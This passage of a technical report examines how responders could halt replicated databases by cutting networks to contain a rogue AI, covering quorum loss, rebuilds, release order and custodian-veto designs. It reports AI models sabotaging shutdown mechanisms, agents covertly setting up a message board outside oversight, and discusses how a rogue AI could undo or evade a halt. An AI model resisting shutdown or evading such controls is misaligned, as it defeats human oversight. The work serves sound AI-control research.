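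Researchers disagree about how much of this requires a new protocol. The Omni-Paxos paper claimed that MultiPaxos, the version of Paxos that builds a log with a stable leader, would deadlock in a five-server cluster if B, C, D and E could each reach only A while C was the leader, because B, D and E could not collect three votes and A would not call an election while it still heard from C. *Re-evaluation on MultiPaxos under partial network partition from the OmniPaxos paper* (2023), by a group at Penn State, rejects this. When B calls an election with a higher number, A promises to support that number and stops answering C. B still cannot win, so A soon hears from no leader, calls its own election and wins.

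The group ran five servers on AWS with timeouts of 50, 500 and 5,000 milliseconds and found that MultiPaxos recovered every time, with less downtime than Omni-Paxos. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) likewise argues that well-designed failure detection is enough. Each side tested its own implementation of MultiPaxos, so the disagreement may be about code more than theory. Both expect A to take over in a good implementation, so a planner should assume that a cut leaving one region connected to all the others will not halt the service.

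Some products already choose leaders by connectivity. In one election mode of the storage system Ceph, the servers that manage a cluster score their connections to one another and share the scores. According to Ceph's *Monitor Elections*, they can then ignore a server outside the quorum if admitting it would not lead to a better leader. Breaking a few links would be unlikely to disrupt such a cluster. None of these remedies lets a server commit a write with fewer votes, so a complete cut is as effective against them as against ordinary Raft.

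### Replicas that lie

Cloudflare's title used the word "Byzantine", which engineers apply to faults where a member of a group gives false or contradictory information. Readers objected that no server had done this. Messages had only gone missing, which is an omission fault, and Lianza and Snook added a postscript saying so. The distinction matters because omission faults are much easier to tolerate. Decentralized Thoughts' *Benign Simplex* (2025), for example, presents a protocol that handles them in any minority of the servers.

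Paxos and Raft do not protect against dishonest replicas. They assume that a replica may crash or stop responding, but that its messages are true. An intruder who controls a replica can make it vote for two candidates or confirm entries it has not stored. Any two majorities of five replicas share at least one replica, and this overlap prevents split brain. If the only shared replica sends false messages, the two majorities can commit different writes at the same log position.

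To do this, a dishonest replica has to communicate with both sides, so a complete cut limits the damage. After a split into AB, CD and E, an intruder in C can add only C's vote to D's, for a total of two. This limit holds only if the servers can verify who cast each vote, because otherwise the intruder could impersonate the missing replicas and supply their votes too.

The greater and much simpler threat to the halt is a dishonest server that tells a client its write has succeeded when no quorum has accepted it. Programs that trust the server would carry on as if the service were working, although the other parts of the network had stopped. An intruder with administrator rights could also change the group's membership, just as a legitimate operator can.

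Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols restore the guarantee by using more replicas and larger quorums. Like the Cassandra consensus protocol, they typically tolerate f dishonest replicas with

n = 3f + 1 replicas and quorums of 2f + 1.

Any two quorums then share at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

replicas. At most f of these are dishonest, so at least one honest replica belongs to both quorums and will not support conflicting decisions. The honest replicas number at least 2f + 1, so they can form a quorum even if all the dishonest ones refuse to take part. In a group of four with f = 1, for example, any two quorums share at least two replicas.

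Clients can protect themselves by waiting for f + 1 identical replies from different replicas. At least one of those replies must come from an honest replica, so a single dishonest server cannot make a client treat a write as accepted when the service has halted.

Larger quorums also make these services easier to halt. If a cut divides the replicas into two pieces with at least f + 1 in each, neither piece has the 2f + 1 votes it needs, and both stop. With seven replicas and f = 2, a cut into four and three halts the Byzantine protocol, which needs five votes, while ordinary Raft would continue with four. Responders could therefore stop the Byzantine service with one clean cut into two pieces, but they would have to split the Raft service into at least three.

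The protection ends if the intruder controls more than f replicas. One company often runs all the replicas of a service with the same software and administrator accounts, so a single stolen password or bug might expose them all. The programs also have faults. Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin (2024), in *Beyond the Whitepaper*, drew on their audits of real Byzantine systems to describe logic errors, concurrency bugs and cryptographic weaknesses.

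Few of the services that responders would want to halt have this protection. According to Lianza and Snook, most general-purpose cluster managers do without it because protocols based on Paxos or Raft are faster and easier to understand. If responders suspect that an intruder controls the replicas of an ordinary etcd or MongoDB cluster, they should also switch those servers off or cut them off from their clients.

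## Keeping the halt in place and lifting it

A halt can end while every link is still cut, because an administrator inside an isolated part of the network may be able to rebuild the service from the replicas there. Responders therefore have to check that the service has stopped in every part, and keep checking until they lift the halt.

### Checking that the service has stopped

Servers usually log the loss of a quorum. In Neo4j, a Raft-based database, the old leader logs that it has stepped down and that no leader is available, according to Neo4j's *Understanding causal cluster quorum and cluster recovery*. In a MongoDB example from Percona, a database support company, an isolated server logs that it is not standing for election because it cannot see a majority. These messages are good evidence about one server and its neighbours, but they give no evidence about other parts of the network,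 where a majority may be working normally.

The commit index, the position of the last committed entry in the log, is more informative. If it rises between two readings, the service is still accepting writes. The length of the log is less reliable because an isolated leader keeps adding entries that it cannot commit. But the commit index also doesn't change when no program is writing, so responders also need test writes.

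A test write should be harmless, such as a new record containing only the region's name and the time, because a write that times out during the halt may still take effect afterwards. In a database with many shards, each write tests only one shard. In the earlier five-region example, a single surviving link left 30% of the shards writable, and a single test write could easily have missed them.

A successful read is weak evidence that a service is working normally. According to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon DynamoDB Global Tables*, when one region of a strongly consistent table loses contact with the others, it returns errors for writes and for reads that must be current, but it still answers possibly outdated reads. A program that requests only reads that may be out of date would appear healthy.

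Silence is even weaker evidence that writes have stopped. When a DynamoDB table in the default mode loses its links, it keeps accepting writes, and only the measurement of how long changes take to arrive from other regions disappears. An operator in another region would see the same gap if the isolated region had lost all its power. According to AWS's *Global tables core concepts*, tables in the strong mode never publish this measurement, so an operator can't infer anything from its absence. Similarly, in an old version of etcd, a program that had asked a minority member to report changes received no reports, even while the majority was making changes.

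Someone therefore has to take readings inside each region, and the cut may block the usual remote access. In Facebook's outage of October 2021, engineers lost many of the internal tools they used to investigate network faults. Engadget reported that the company had to send staff to data centres that were hard to enter and contained equipment that was hard to modify. Responders could place staff on site beforehand or keep a separate management connection. That connection must not carry traffic between replicas, because that would reconnect the regions.

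### Rebuilding a service from the surviving replicas

Gardener, an open-source project for running Kubernetes clusters, distinguishes temporary from permanent quorum loss. According to its *Recovery from Quorum Loss*, etcd resumes safely by itself after a network partition. After permanent damage to most members, such as disk corruption, an operator has to rebuild the cluster by hand as a last resort. An administrator in an isolated region may not know which has happened and can't find out from the database.

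Procedures differ, but the administrator generally chooses a surviving replica and makes it treat the survivors, or itself alone, as the whole group. The survivors then have a quorum of this smaller group and can elect a leader without messages from the missing replicas. MongoDB's *Reconfigure Self-Managed Replica Set for Unavailable Members* gives the example of a database spread over distant sites where no site can reach a majority, the situation responders would have created. According to etcd's *Disaster recovery*, a copy of one member's data is enough to start a new etcd cluster on other machines.

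A rebuild can be quick. PingCAP's *Online Unsafe Recovery* estimates that TiDB usually needs 30 to 100 seconds (3 to 10 heartbeat periods of ten seconds each). Confluent's *Disaster Recovery for Multi-Region KRaft Clusters* describes a tool that rebuilds the voting group of Kafka, a system for passing streams of messages between programs. The tool works in two steps, with default time limits of 5 and 15 minutes.

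The survivors may lack writes that the service had already confirmed. Confluent gives an example in which they lack nothing: six voters, three in each of two regions. A write needs four votes, so if one region fails, at least one voter in the other holds each committed write. Most halted services are less fortunate. Suppose a service has V votes and an isolated piece holds s of them. A committed write is on at least ⌊V/2⌋ + 1 replicas, so it must have a copy inside the piece only if the number of missing replicas is too small to make a majority:

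V − s ≤ ⌊V/2⌋.

Since the piece has halted, s is also at most ⌊V/2⌋. Both conditions can hold only if V is even and s is V/2.

In every other case, a rebuild may lose confirmed writes. For example, after a split into AB, CD and E, a payment confirmed just before the cut may be stored only on C, D and E. If an administrator rebuilds the service in AB, the rebuilt version will not include that payment.

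Starting from the wrong survivor can lose more data. Confluent and Elastic both advise comparing survivors the way Raft voters compare candidates, first by latest term, then by position if the terms are equal.

*Consul disaster recovery*, a question by randomswdev on HashiCorp's forum, cites the company's recovery guide as warning that a rebuild can also commit writes that the service had never committed. This presumably happens because the chosen server has uncommitted entries on its disk and no majority to check them against. A command that a rogue AI sent just before the cut could take effect this way.

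### Traces of a rebuild

| Product | What a rebuild may lose | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Writes that a majority had confirmed | The configuration's version number rises by tens or hundreds of thousands |
| Kafka | Metadata that only the missing voters held | A progress record, if the administrator used Confluent's tool |
| Elasticsearch | An unpredictable amount of data | A new cluster identifier |
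| etcd, restored from a copy | Changes made after the copy | New cluster and member identifiers |
| TiDB | Recent changes, or all of a range that has no surviving replica | A list of the affected tables |

Some of these traces are easy to miss or remove. Confluent's instructions end with deleting the progress record. Elasticsearch cannot identify what it has lost after a rebuild, according to a reply in the forum thread *Master not discovered or elected yet*. Responders should therefore record each service's membership, identifiers and configuration version before the cut, so they can check for changes during the halt and again before restoring any links.

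### Who can authorise a rebuild

When a company runs its own database, anyone with administrator rights on a surviving server can usually start a rebuild. Some tools ask for confirmation, but only from the person who typed the command. TiDB refuses to remove a server that is still healthy and connected, but this would not protect a halt, because the servers across the partition are disconnected.

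In a managed service, authority to lift the halt is divided between the provider and the customer. MongoDB does not let Atlas customers run its reconfiguration command directly, but they can force the change through the Atlas website, according to MongoDB's *Reconfigure a Replica Set During a Regional Outage*. They add servers in a working region to form a new majority and tick a box to accept the risks. Atlas allows this if at least one server that can become primary remains outside the failed regions. Responders who want to keep an Atlas database halted would therefore need cooperation from both MongoDB and the customer. For the internal databases behind a provider's control plane, the provider's engineers decide whether to lift the halt.

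Vendors have so far kept a person involved in recovery. MongoDB warns against forcing a new configuration from an automatic script and says its Kubernetes software never starts a forced rebuild by itself. Gardener plans to automate the recovery steps for etcd, but an operator would still have to decide that the quorum loss is permanent.

The halt therefore lasts only while everyone with administrative access wants it to last. In a split into AB, CD and E, one person with access to E alone can end the halt there, and so can an AI system that has stolen that person's password. Responders need control over every account that can administer a replica or read a backup, in every piece of the network. They should change the permissions before cutting the network, because changing permissions is itself a write and may fail once the halt begins.

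Legal authority to order a halt has the same gap. Perez's proposed agency could order infrastructure firms to interrupt an activity, but to keep this kind of halt in place, the order would also have to forbid rebuilding and bind the firms' customers, many of whom can rebuild their databases themselves.

### Pressure to restore service

Many customers will want to end the halt for ordinary business reasons. On Kafka's mailing list, an operator named Abhijeet asked for the most reliable way to force a surviving server into service after the loss of three of five voters, and was willing to lose some metadata to get the business running. Providers are also under pressure to end the halt. In its service agreement for DynamoDB global tables, AWS promises 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, so a halt of a few hours would use up decades of that allowance.

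A halt would also harm people with no connection to the threat, and the drone strikes on AWS's Gulf sites in March 2026 give some idea of how. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), AWS confirmed damage to services that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* described residents who could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance. A network cut might do less harm, because the strikes destroyed equipment as well as halting databases. But an emergency halt could cover more regions, leaving customers fewer places to move to.

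Hospitals would face a similar problem if their records were in a halted database. Staff might still be able to look up a patient's record, and in a complete halt it would be the latest version saved. But they could not save a new prescription or test result until the halt ended, so they would need a paper system they could start using within minutes.

The number of bystanders affected depends mostly on which quorum responders choose to break. Halting one company's database affects that company and its users, while halting the database behind a region's control plane affects every customer in the region. Responders could warn hospitals and banks beforehand so they can prepare, but the warning might also reach the AI or whoever controls it. A narrower target reduces that risk because fewer organisations need a warning.

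### Rehearsing a cut

AWS extended its fault-testing service to strongly consistent tables in January 2026 (*Amazon DynamoDB global tables with multi-Region strong consistency*, 2026). During a test, the isolated region returns the same errors programs would get in a real disruption, and customers cannot change the table's settings in any region. AWS advises customers to start with tests of 10 to 15 minutes on a noncritical table and to set an error limit that stops the test automatically. AWS says that one experiment can last up to 12 hours, and that a broader test blocks application traffic from one region to another and pauses replication between them.

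AWS's table test isolates only one region, so it shows whether programs move to another. Responders who want a complete halt need to know what happens when programs can't move.

According to MongoDB's *Simulate Regional Outage*, an owner of an Atlas project or organisation can test a halt by cutting the network connections of more than half of the servers eligible to become primary, as long as at least one stays connected. The database then has no primary and accepts no writes. The customer can end the test by restoring the connections, or can practise a forced rebuild instead. Otherwise, the test expires after one, three or seven days (three by default). Atlas checks for expired tests only once every 24 hours, so a test could run up to a day longer than planned. Atlas also suppresses the usual alert that a database has no primary, so the test does not show whether that alert works.

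Microsoft's *Proving application resilience on Azure with Chaos Studio* describes Azure's "Availability Zone Down" test as shutting down virtual machines zone by zone, which resembles a power failure. The test is a poor guide to a network cut because, as the Paris region showed, switching off a building and isolating it from the network can have opposite effects on a quorum.

Disabling a region in an AWS account is a bad way to imitate a cut, because after 20 hours DynamoDB permanently converts any replicas of global tables there into separate tables.

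Customers' tests also don't cover the provider's own control plane. Only the provider can rehearse halting it, and would have to use a region without customers or accept a real outage.

### The order of release

Responders should confirm that the threat is gone before they reconnect the network, because reconnecting it also restores the links of any surviving copy of the AI. In each partition, they need to switch off or quarantine the machines the AI used, replace the passwords it could have read, and look for signs of a rebuild. They should also read the uncommitted entries at the end of each replica's log, since one of these may be the AI's last command.

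Clients should stay disconnected while engineers restore the links between regions, because a service starts writing again as soon as one group of connected replicas has a quorum. That may happen long before the last region is reconnected.

The order in which the regions reconnect can affect whether a suspicious entry commits. In the earlier split into AB, C and DE, only D and E held an uncommitted entry, which could still commit if all the links returned together. If responders distrust such an entry, they can first connect C to A and B, so that these three can elect a leader and commit a new entry at the same position. When D and E return, that leader overwrites the suspicious entry. This works only if A, B and C do not hold the suspicious entry, so responders should check them before reconnecting C. They should restore all the paths between A, B and C at once, because unstable partial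 connections can trigger the Raft bugs described above.

The replicas then need time to catch up. Synadia, the company behind the messaging system NATS, says that after a group's servers return, it may need seconds to minutes to elect a leader and replay its log. After an AWS test ends, the isolated region of a strongly consistent table may also keep returning errors briefly while it catches up.

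The next step is to update permissions, as Google's Paris outage shows. After the regional database returned, Google Cloud kept the identity service closed for almost two more hours. Most of the access rules the service enforces are global, and customers elsewhere had continued to change them, but Paris had received no updates for 13 hours. If a customer had removed someone's access to a storage area during that time, the Paris service would still have let that person in. Google therefore synchronised all the missed changes before it allowed any requests.

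Synchronising a region before reopening it would matter even more after a halt aimed at a rogue AI. Responders would probably have spent the halt revoking the AI's credentials in every region they could reach, and a region that reopened too early would still accept those credentials. Google planned to reduce the synchronisation time to less than 15 minutes, which would remove most of the temptation to skip this step.

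Disks and virtual machines can then restart in stages. In Paris, so many of Google's disks were starting at once that the software checking their health reported false errors. Engineers had to confirm that the disks were sound before continuing. Facebook also restarted its services gradually in 2021 because it feared that a surge in demand for power and computing would cause more crashes.

Operators readmit clients last, a few at a time where possible. Many clients will have been retrying for hours, and AWS warns that their combined requests can overload a table as it recovers.

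### Rejoining after a halt or after a rebuild

Suppose the service in AB, CD and E committed entry 40 just before the cut and then halted for three days. After the links return, Raft's ordinary rules settle the few uncommitted entries that may follow entry 40. Nobody has to compare databases by hand, and the service does not have to withdraw any confirmation it gave a client.

Suppose an administrator rebuilt the service in AB on the first day, and it has since confirmed 5,000 new writes as entries 41 to 5,040. C, D and E have no record of the rebuild, and their configuration still lists five members. If engineers restore the link between CD and E, those three replicas form a majority of the old group, so they can elect a leader and confirm a different entry 41. Two versions of the service are then running, although every link to AB is still cut. Confluent warns of the same danger and tells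 operators to keep the missing region offline until the rebuild is complete.

Raft has no rule for merging the two versions, because each side has confirmed its writes to clients under its own membership. Neo4j warns in its guide that the new writes may conflict with the old ones, with no clear way to resolve this. Elastic says the metadata of two Elasticsearch clusters can't be merged safely. GitHub faced a similar choice after a 43-second partition and spent most of a day dealing with it.

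If responders find that someone has rebuilt a service during the halt, they should keep the other replicas isolated and copy their disks before choosing which version of the data to continue from. An operator then sets aside the old data on the remaining replicas before they rejoin, and lets them fetch the chosen version from its leader, as Confluent recommends. Someone has to check each confirmed write that exists only in the saved copies against what happened later, then restore it by hand.

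Programs that depend on the service may need repair too. etcd counts changes to its data with a revision number, and a cluster restored from an older copy can have a lower number than its clients last received. Kubernetes components that keep their own copy of etcd's data may then miss changes to the original and behave unpredictably. To prevent this, etcd's developers recommend raising the restored revision number by a large amount, such as a billion, and invalidating the clients' copies.

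## Designing a service so that isolation halts it

Responders who try to halt an ordinary replicated service are working against its design. They may have to make several cuts at once, turn off features that shrink the quorum, and stop administrators from rebuilding the service afterwards. An operator who expects to need to halt a service could instead build it to stop when one particular site is isolated.

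Other industries have long treated a missing signal as a reason to stop. Perez describes an 1898 rule of London's Metropolitan Railway that required drivers to stop if their train set off a warning detonator on the track, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. In many chemical plants, a loss of power or of a control signal moves the process towards a safe state. Replicated databases, by contrast, usually keep running without a site that stops responding. No published protocol or product appears to include a vote meant to halt a service, so the designs that follow are untested extensions of ordinary voting rules.

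### A custodian with a veto

Suppose a service keeps full copies of its data in regions A, B and C, each with one vote. A fourth site, K, is the custodian, run by an organisation with authority to order a halt. K votes on every write and every election but can't become the leader. Like an ordinary witness, it doesn't need a full copy of the database.

K must have enough votes that no quorum can form without it, so that isolating K stops the service everywhere. But it must have too few votes to form a quorum alone, because otherwise the service could confirm a write that no region had stored.

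Let the other sites hold n votes in total and K hold w. A simple majority is more than (n + w)/2 votes. K has a veto if the others together cannot reach a majority:

n ≤ (n + w)/2, which means n ≤ w.

K has no power to act alone if its own votes are not a majority:

w ≤ (n + w)/2, which means w ≤ n.

Both conditions hold only when w = n. If K has n − 1 votes, the total is 2n − 1 and a majority is n, which the other sites already hold. If K has n + 1, the total is 2n + 1 and a majority is n + 1, which K holds by itself. With three regions, the possibilities are:

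| K's votes | Total | Votes needed | Can A, B and C write without K? | Can K act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | No | No |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |

Because K has three of the six votes, responders can halt the whole service by isolating K. In an ordinary layout with one vote in each of three regions, they would have to cut all three links. K's staff can also halt the service by switching off its votes, without touching the network. If responders isolate only A, that region halts and the remaining sites continue with five of the six votes.

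Research on weighted voting tries to prevent this arrangement. *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (2023) defines a quorum as a set of servers with more than half of the total weight. It warns that, without a limit on the weights, more than half of the voting power could end up with a group of servers small enough that the system should survive losing all of them. K has exactly half, which is enough to stop the service if K crashes. *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication* (2026) looks for the weights that minimize delay. To keep the service available, it requires that some quorum of correct replicas remain whichever replicas are faulty, up to the number the system tolerates, a condition that a custodian deliberately breaks.

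The closest published idea concerns durability. Frank and colleagues consider seven Raft servers, three of which are much more reliable than the other four. Raft might store a write on only the less reliable servers, so they suggest requiring every quorum to include at least one reliable server. They calculate that this would raise the data's durability to 99.994%. Any of the three reliable servers would meet this requirement, so isolating one would not halt the service.

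### Keeping each write in more than one region

When K has n votes, K and any single region form a quorum, so the service can confirm a payment that only A has stored. The leader normally sends the payment to B and C as well, but if A is destroyed before then, the only copy is lost.

If K records the term and position of each entry it approves, it won't vote for B or C, because their logs are out of date. The service then stays down until someone restores A or decides to abandon the payment. If K keeps no such record, B can win an election and the service can resume with no record of the payment.

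A better rule is that every quorum, for both writes and elections, must contain K and a majority of the regions. With regions A, B and C, a quorum needs K and any two of them, so every confirmed write is stored in at least two regions.

Any two quorums still share at least one region as well as K, because each contains a majority of the regions and any two majorities overlap. If one quorum confirmed a write and another is voting for a new leader, the shared region has the write and will reject any candidate that lacks it.

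The shared region also limits what an intruder at K could do. If K and one region are enough for a quorum, {K, A} and {K, B} have only K in common. A dishonest K could then support A and B as leaders in the same term and let them confirm different writes. If every quorum also needs a majority of the regions, any two quorums share an honest region, which votes only once per term.

A simple majority cannot produce this rule, however the votes are assigned. For K to be able to block a quorum but not form one alone, w must equal n, and then K and any one region form a quorum. The software therefore has to let the operator raise the threshold. For three regions, K could have two votes and each region one, with four of the five required. A, B and C together have only three votes, and so do K and one region, but K and two regions have four. For five regions, K would need three votes, and a quorum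 would need six of the eight.

Requiring a majority of the regions also makes the service easier to halt. If a cut leaves K and A on one side and B and C on the other, neither side has a quorum, whereas K and A could have continued if one region had been enough. But to isolate K, responders still have to close every path to it. If K can reach only A, and A can reach B and C, A can become leader and collect the votes it needs.

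The operator would have to turn off dynamic quorum and forbid forced rebuilds. Otherwise, an administrator could remove K from the group. The replicas could require K's digital signature on any change of membership, but someone with full control of a server can replace the software that enforces this. Clients could also check for K's signature on every confirmed write and reject a rebuilt service whose writes lack it. This would protect honest clients, but a rogue AI could leave the check out of its own programs.

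### What a custodian costs in downtime

Assume that each of the three regions works 99.9% of the time and that they fail independently. Frank and colleagues calculate the reliability of a consensus protocol by adding up the probabilities of the combinations of failures it can survive. Here it is easier to add up the ones it can't. An ordinary majority is lost when two or three regions are down together:

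3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected downtime is about 1.6 minutes.

If a quorum also requires K's vote, and K works 99.95% of the time, K's outages alone halt the service for 4 hours and 23 minutes a year. Adding the original 1.6 minutes brings the total to about 4.4 hours, more than 160 times the downtime without K. Because almost all of it comes from K, an operator who already accepts a custodian would save less than two minutes a year by letting K and a single region form a quorum, which is too little to justify the risk of leaving a write in only one place.

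Real failures are not independent. Frank and colleagues note that they cluster around software rollouts and sudden changes in workload, and that attacks often compromise a whole class of machines. The table shows how shared failures would change the two estimates if K still failed independently of the regions.

| How the regions fail | Majority of three regions | K and a majority of regions |
|---|---|---|
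| Independently | 1.6 minutes a year | 4.4 hours a year |
| Independently, plus 10 minutes a year when all fail together | 11.6 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Always together | 8.8 hours | 13.1 hours |

The figure of 1.6 minutes depends on two rare events seldom coinciding, so even a few shared failures can multiply it. K's downtime requires only one failure at one site. Adding a custodian therefore probably multiplies downtime by less than 160, though it still adds hours a year.

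An operator could reduce the downtime by replicating the custodian too. Suppose K consists of three sites, each working 99.95% of the time, and a quorum needs two of them plus a majority of the regions. If all the sites fail independently, the expected downtime falls to about two minutes a year. But three sites with one owner and the same software would share many faults, and a bad update that disabled them for an hour would cause far more downtime than the calculation predicts. Responders would also have to isolate two custodian sites instead of one.

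Each write also has to wait for K's reply. K could instead grant the regions a lease of, say, ten minutes and renew it every minute. Writes would then be faster, and K could be down for up to nine minutes without stopping the service. But the service could also continue for up to ten minutes after responders isolated K.

### Two regions with equal votes

If a service's quorum always requires votes from both of its two regions, either region can halt the service. Cutting the link between the regions halts both, and the design needs no outside custodian. But the service also stops when either region fails. If each region is available 99.9% of the time, the service is down for about 17.5 hours a year, four times as much as with the custodian design.

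In Spanner's dual-region layout, isolating either region halts the database, but after a failover to one region, the database can run without the other. An account needs only the `spanner.databases.changequorum` permission to start this failover, according to *Method*, Google Cloud's technical reference for the command.

A customer who wanted the halt to last could remove this permission from every ordinary account, but would still need Google's agreement not to intervene. Responders could detect a switch because the console then shows the name of the serving region instead of "Dual-region", according to Google Cloud's *Change dual-region quorum*. If an administrator switches to the failed region by mistake, the database stays unavailable until that region returns.

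### Programs that stop unless a store renews their permission

A halted database does not stop programs that never consult it. A designer could change that by giving each program a permit that expires:

1. The machine that hosts the program obtains a ten-minute permit from a replicated store and renews it every minute.
2. Each renewal is a write, so it needs a quorum.
3. After responders halt the store, renewals fail, and the host shuts the program down nine to ten minutes later.

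The program must not control the check. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, some of them in up to 97% of runs. The permit must also cover the machine, not just the agents' official means of coordination. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test set up their own message board in a software repository they were meant only to read, and halting a coordination database would not have closed the board.

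The most thorough version would put the check in the processor. Perez discusses proposals for AI chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation, but points out that their value depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-enabled limits their lowest rating for technological readiness, which means that even working prototypes are lacking. They give software controls the same rating and warn that these may be easier to subvert. They give their highest rating to data-centre controls, such as switches that disable chips. For now, data-centre equipment that turns machines off when their permits expire is therefore probably more practical.

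This design gives up static stability, which kept AWS's virtual machines running through the outage of October 2025. If those machines had depended on ten-minute permits stored in DynamoDB, they would probably all have stopped, then tried to restart at the same time when DynamoDB recovered. Patroni's failsafe mode is meant to prevent the same kind of outage.

### Why operators would object

Operators would object first to the outages. If DynamoDB global tables depended on a single custodian with 99.95% availability, AWS could not keep its availability promise for them. Replicating the custodian helps with equipment failures but not with halts ordered by mistake. Perez suggests that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, for example by continuing to triage patients or authorise payments. This would reduce the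 harm of a mistaken halt, but Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity rules or AI laws.

A custodian would also attract attackers. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. It was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. An attacker could similarly disable K to cause an outage or take it over to keep a service running against orders. If every quorum also needs a majority of the regions, an intruder who controls only K can stop the service but cannot write to it alone or split it in two. The threat of a shutdown might still be enough for extortion.

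An attacker might be able to impersonate someone with authority instead of breaking in. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. The custodian's staff would need a reliable way to verify who had issued a stop order and whether that person had the authority to issue it.

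The concern about concentrated power is harder to answer. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two AI models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. According to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. A custodian would make such an order quicker to carry out and harder for the company to resist. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that measures for halting AI would significantly expand governments' authority, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems exist would require much more invasive ones.

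The replicated custodian would partly solve this. Three independent institutions could each run one of its sites, with their servers approving ordinary writes automatically. A halt would then require two institutions to withhold their votes, so no single official, thief or court could impose one. However, the institutions would need time to agree, and a fast-moving attack might not leave them enough. Perez would also require emergency orders to state their reasons, expire soon unless renewed, and be open to prompt review, and these limits would suit a custodian too.

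### Workloads that could justify the cost

These objections are strong enough to rule out a custodian for most cloud services. They matter less for a service that can pause for hours without much harm but could do great harm if nobody could stop it.

A rough comparison helps. Let d be the extra hours of downtime a year, c the cost of each hour, p the yearly probability that responders will need the halt, s the probability that it works when needed, and H the harm it would then prevent. The custodian is worth having if

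p × s × H > c × d.

Suppose a large AI training run loses $100,000 for every idle hour. If the custodian adds 4.4 idle hours a year, it costs $440,000 a year. If p is one in a thousand and s is one half, the custodian is worth its cost only if the halt would prevent at least $880 million of harm. Nobody has reliable values for p or s, and s would be much smaller if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

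Large training runs are among the better candidates because they save their progress and can resume. A custodian for the software that coordinates such a run could stop it, provided the machines cannot continue without that software. Services that start large groups of AI chips or issue credentials to fleets of agents are also reasonable candidates. Halting these services would prevent expansion immediately, and existing agents would lose access as their credentials expired. Operators would need to keep these services separate from those their other customers use, or the halt would affect those customers too.

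Hospital records, payment ledgers and a region's general identity service are poor candidates for this design. Losing writes to them for a few hours could cause serious harm every year, while a rogue AI might not depend on them.
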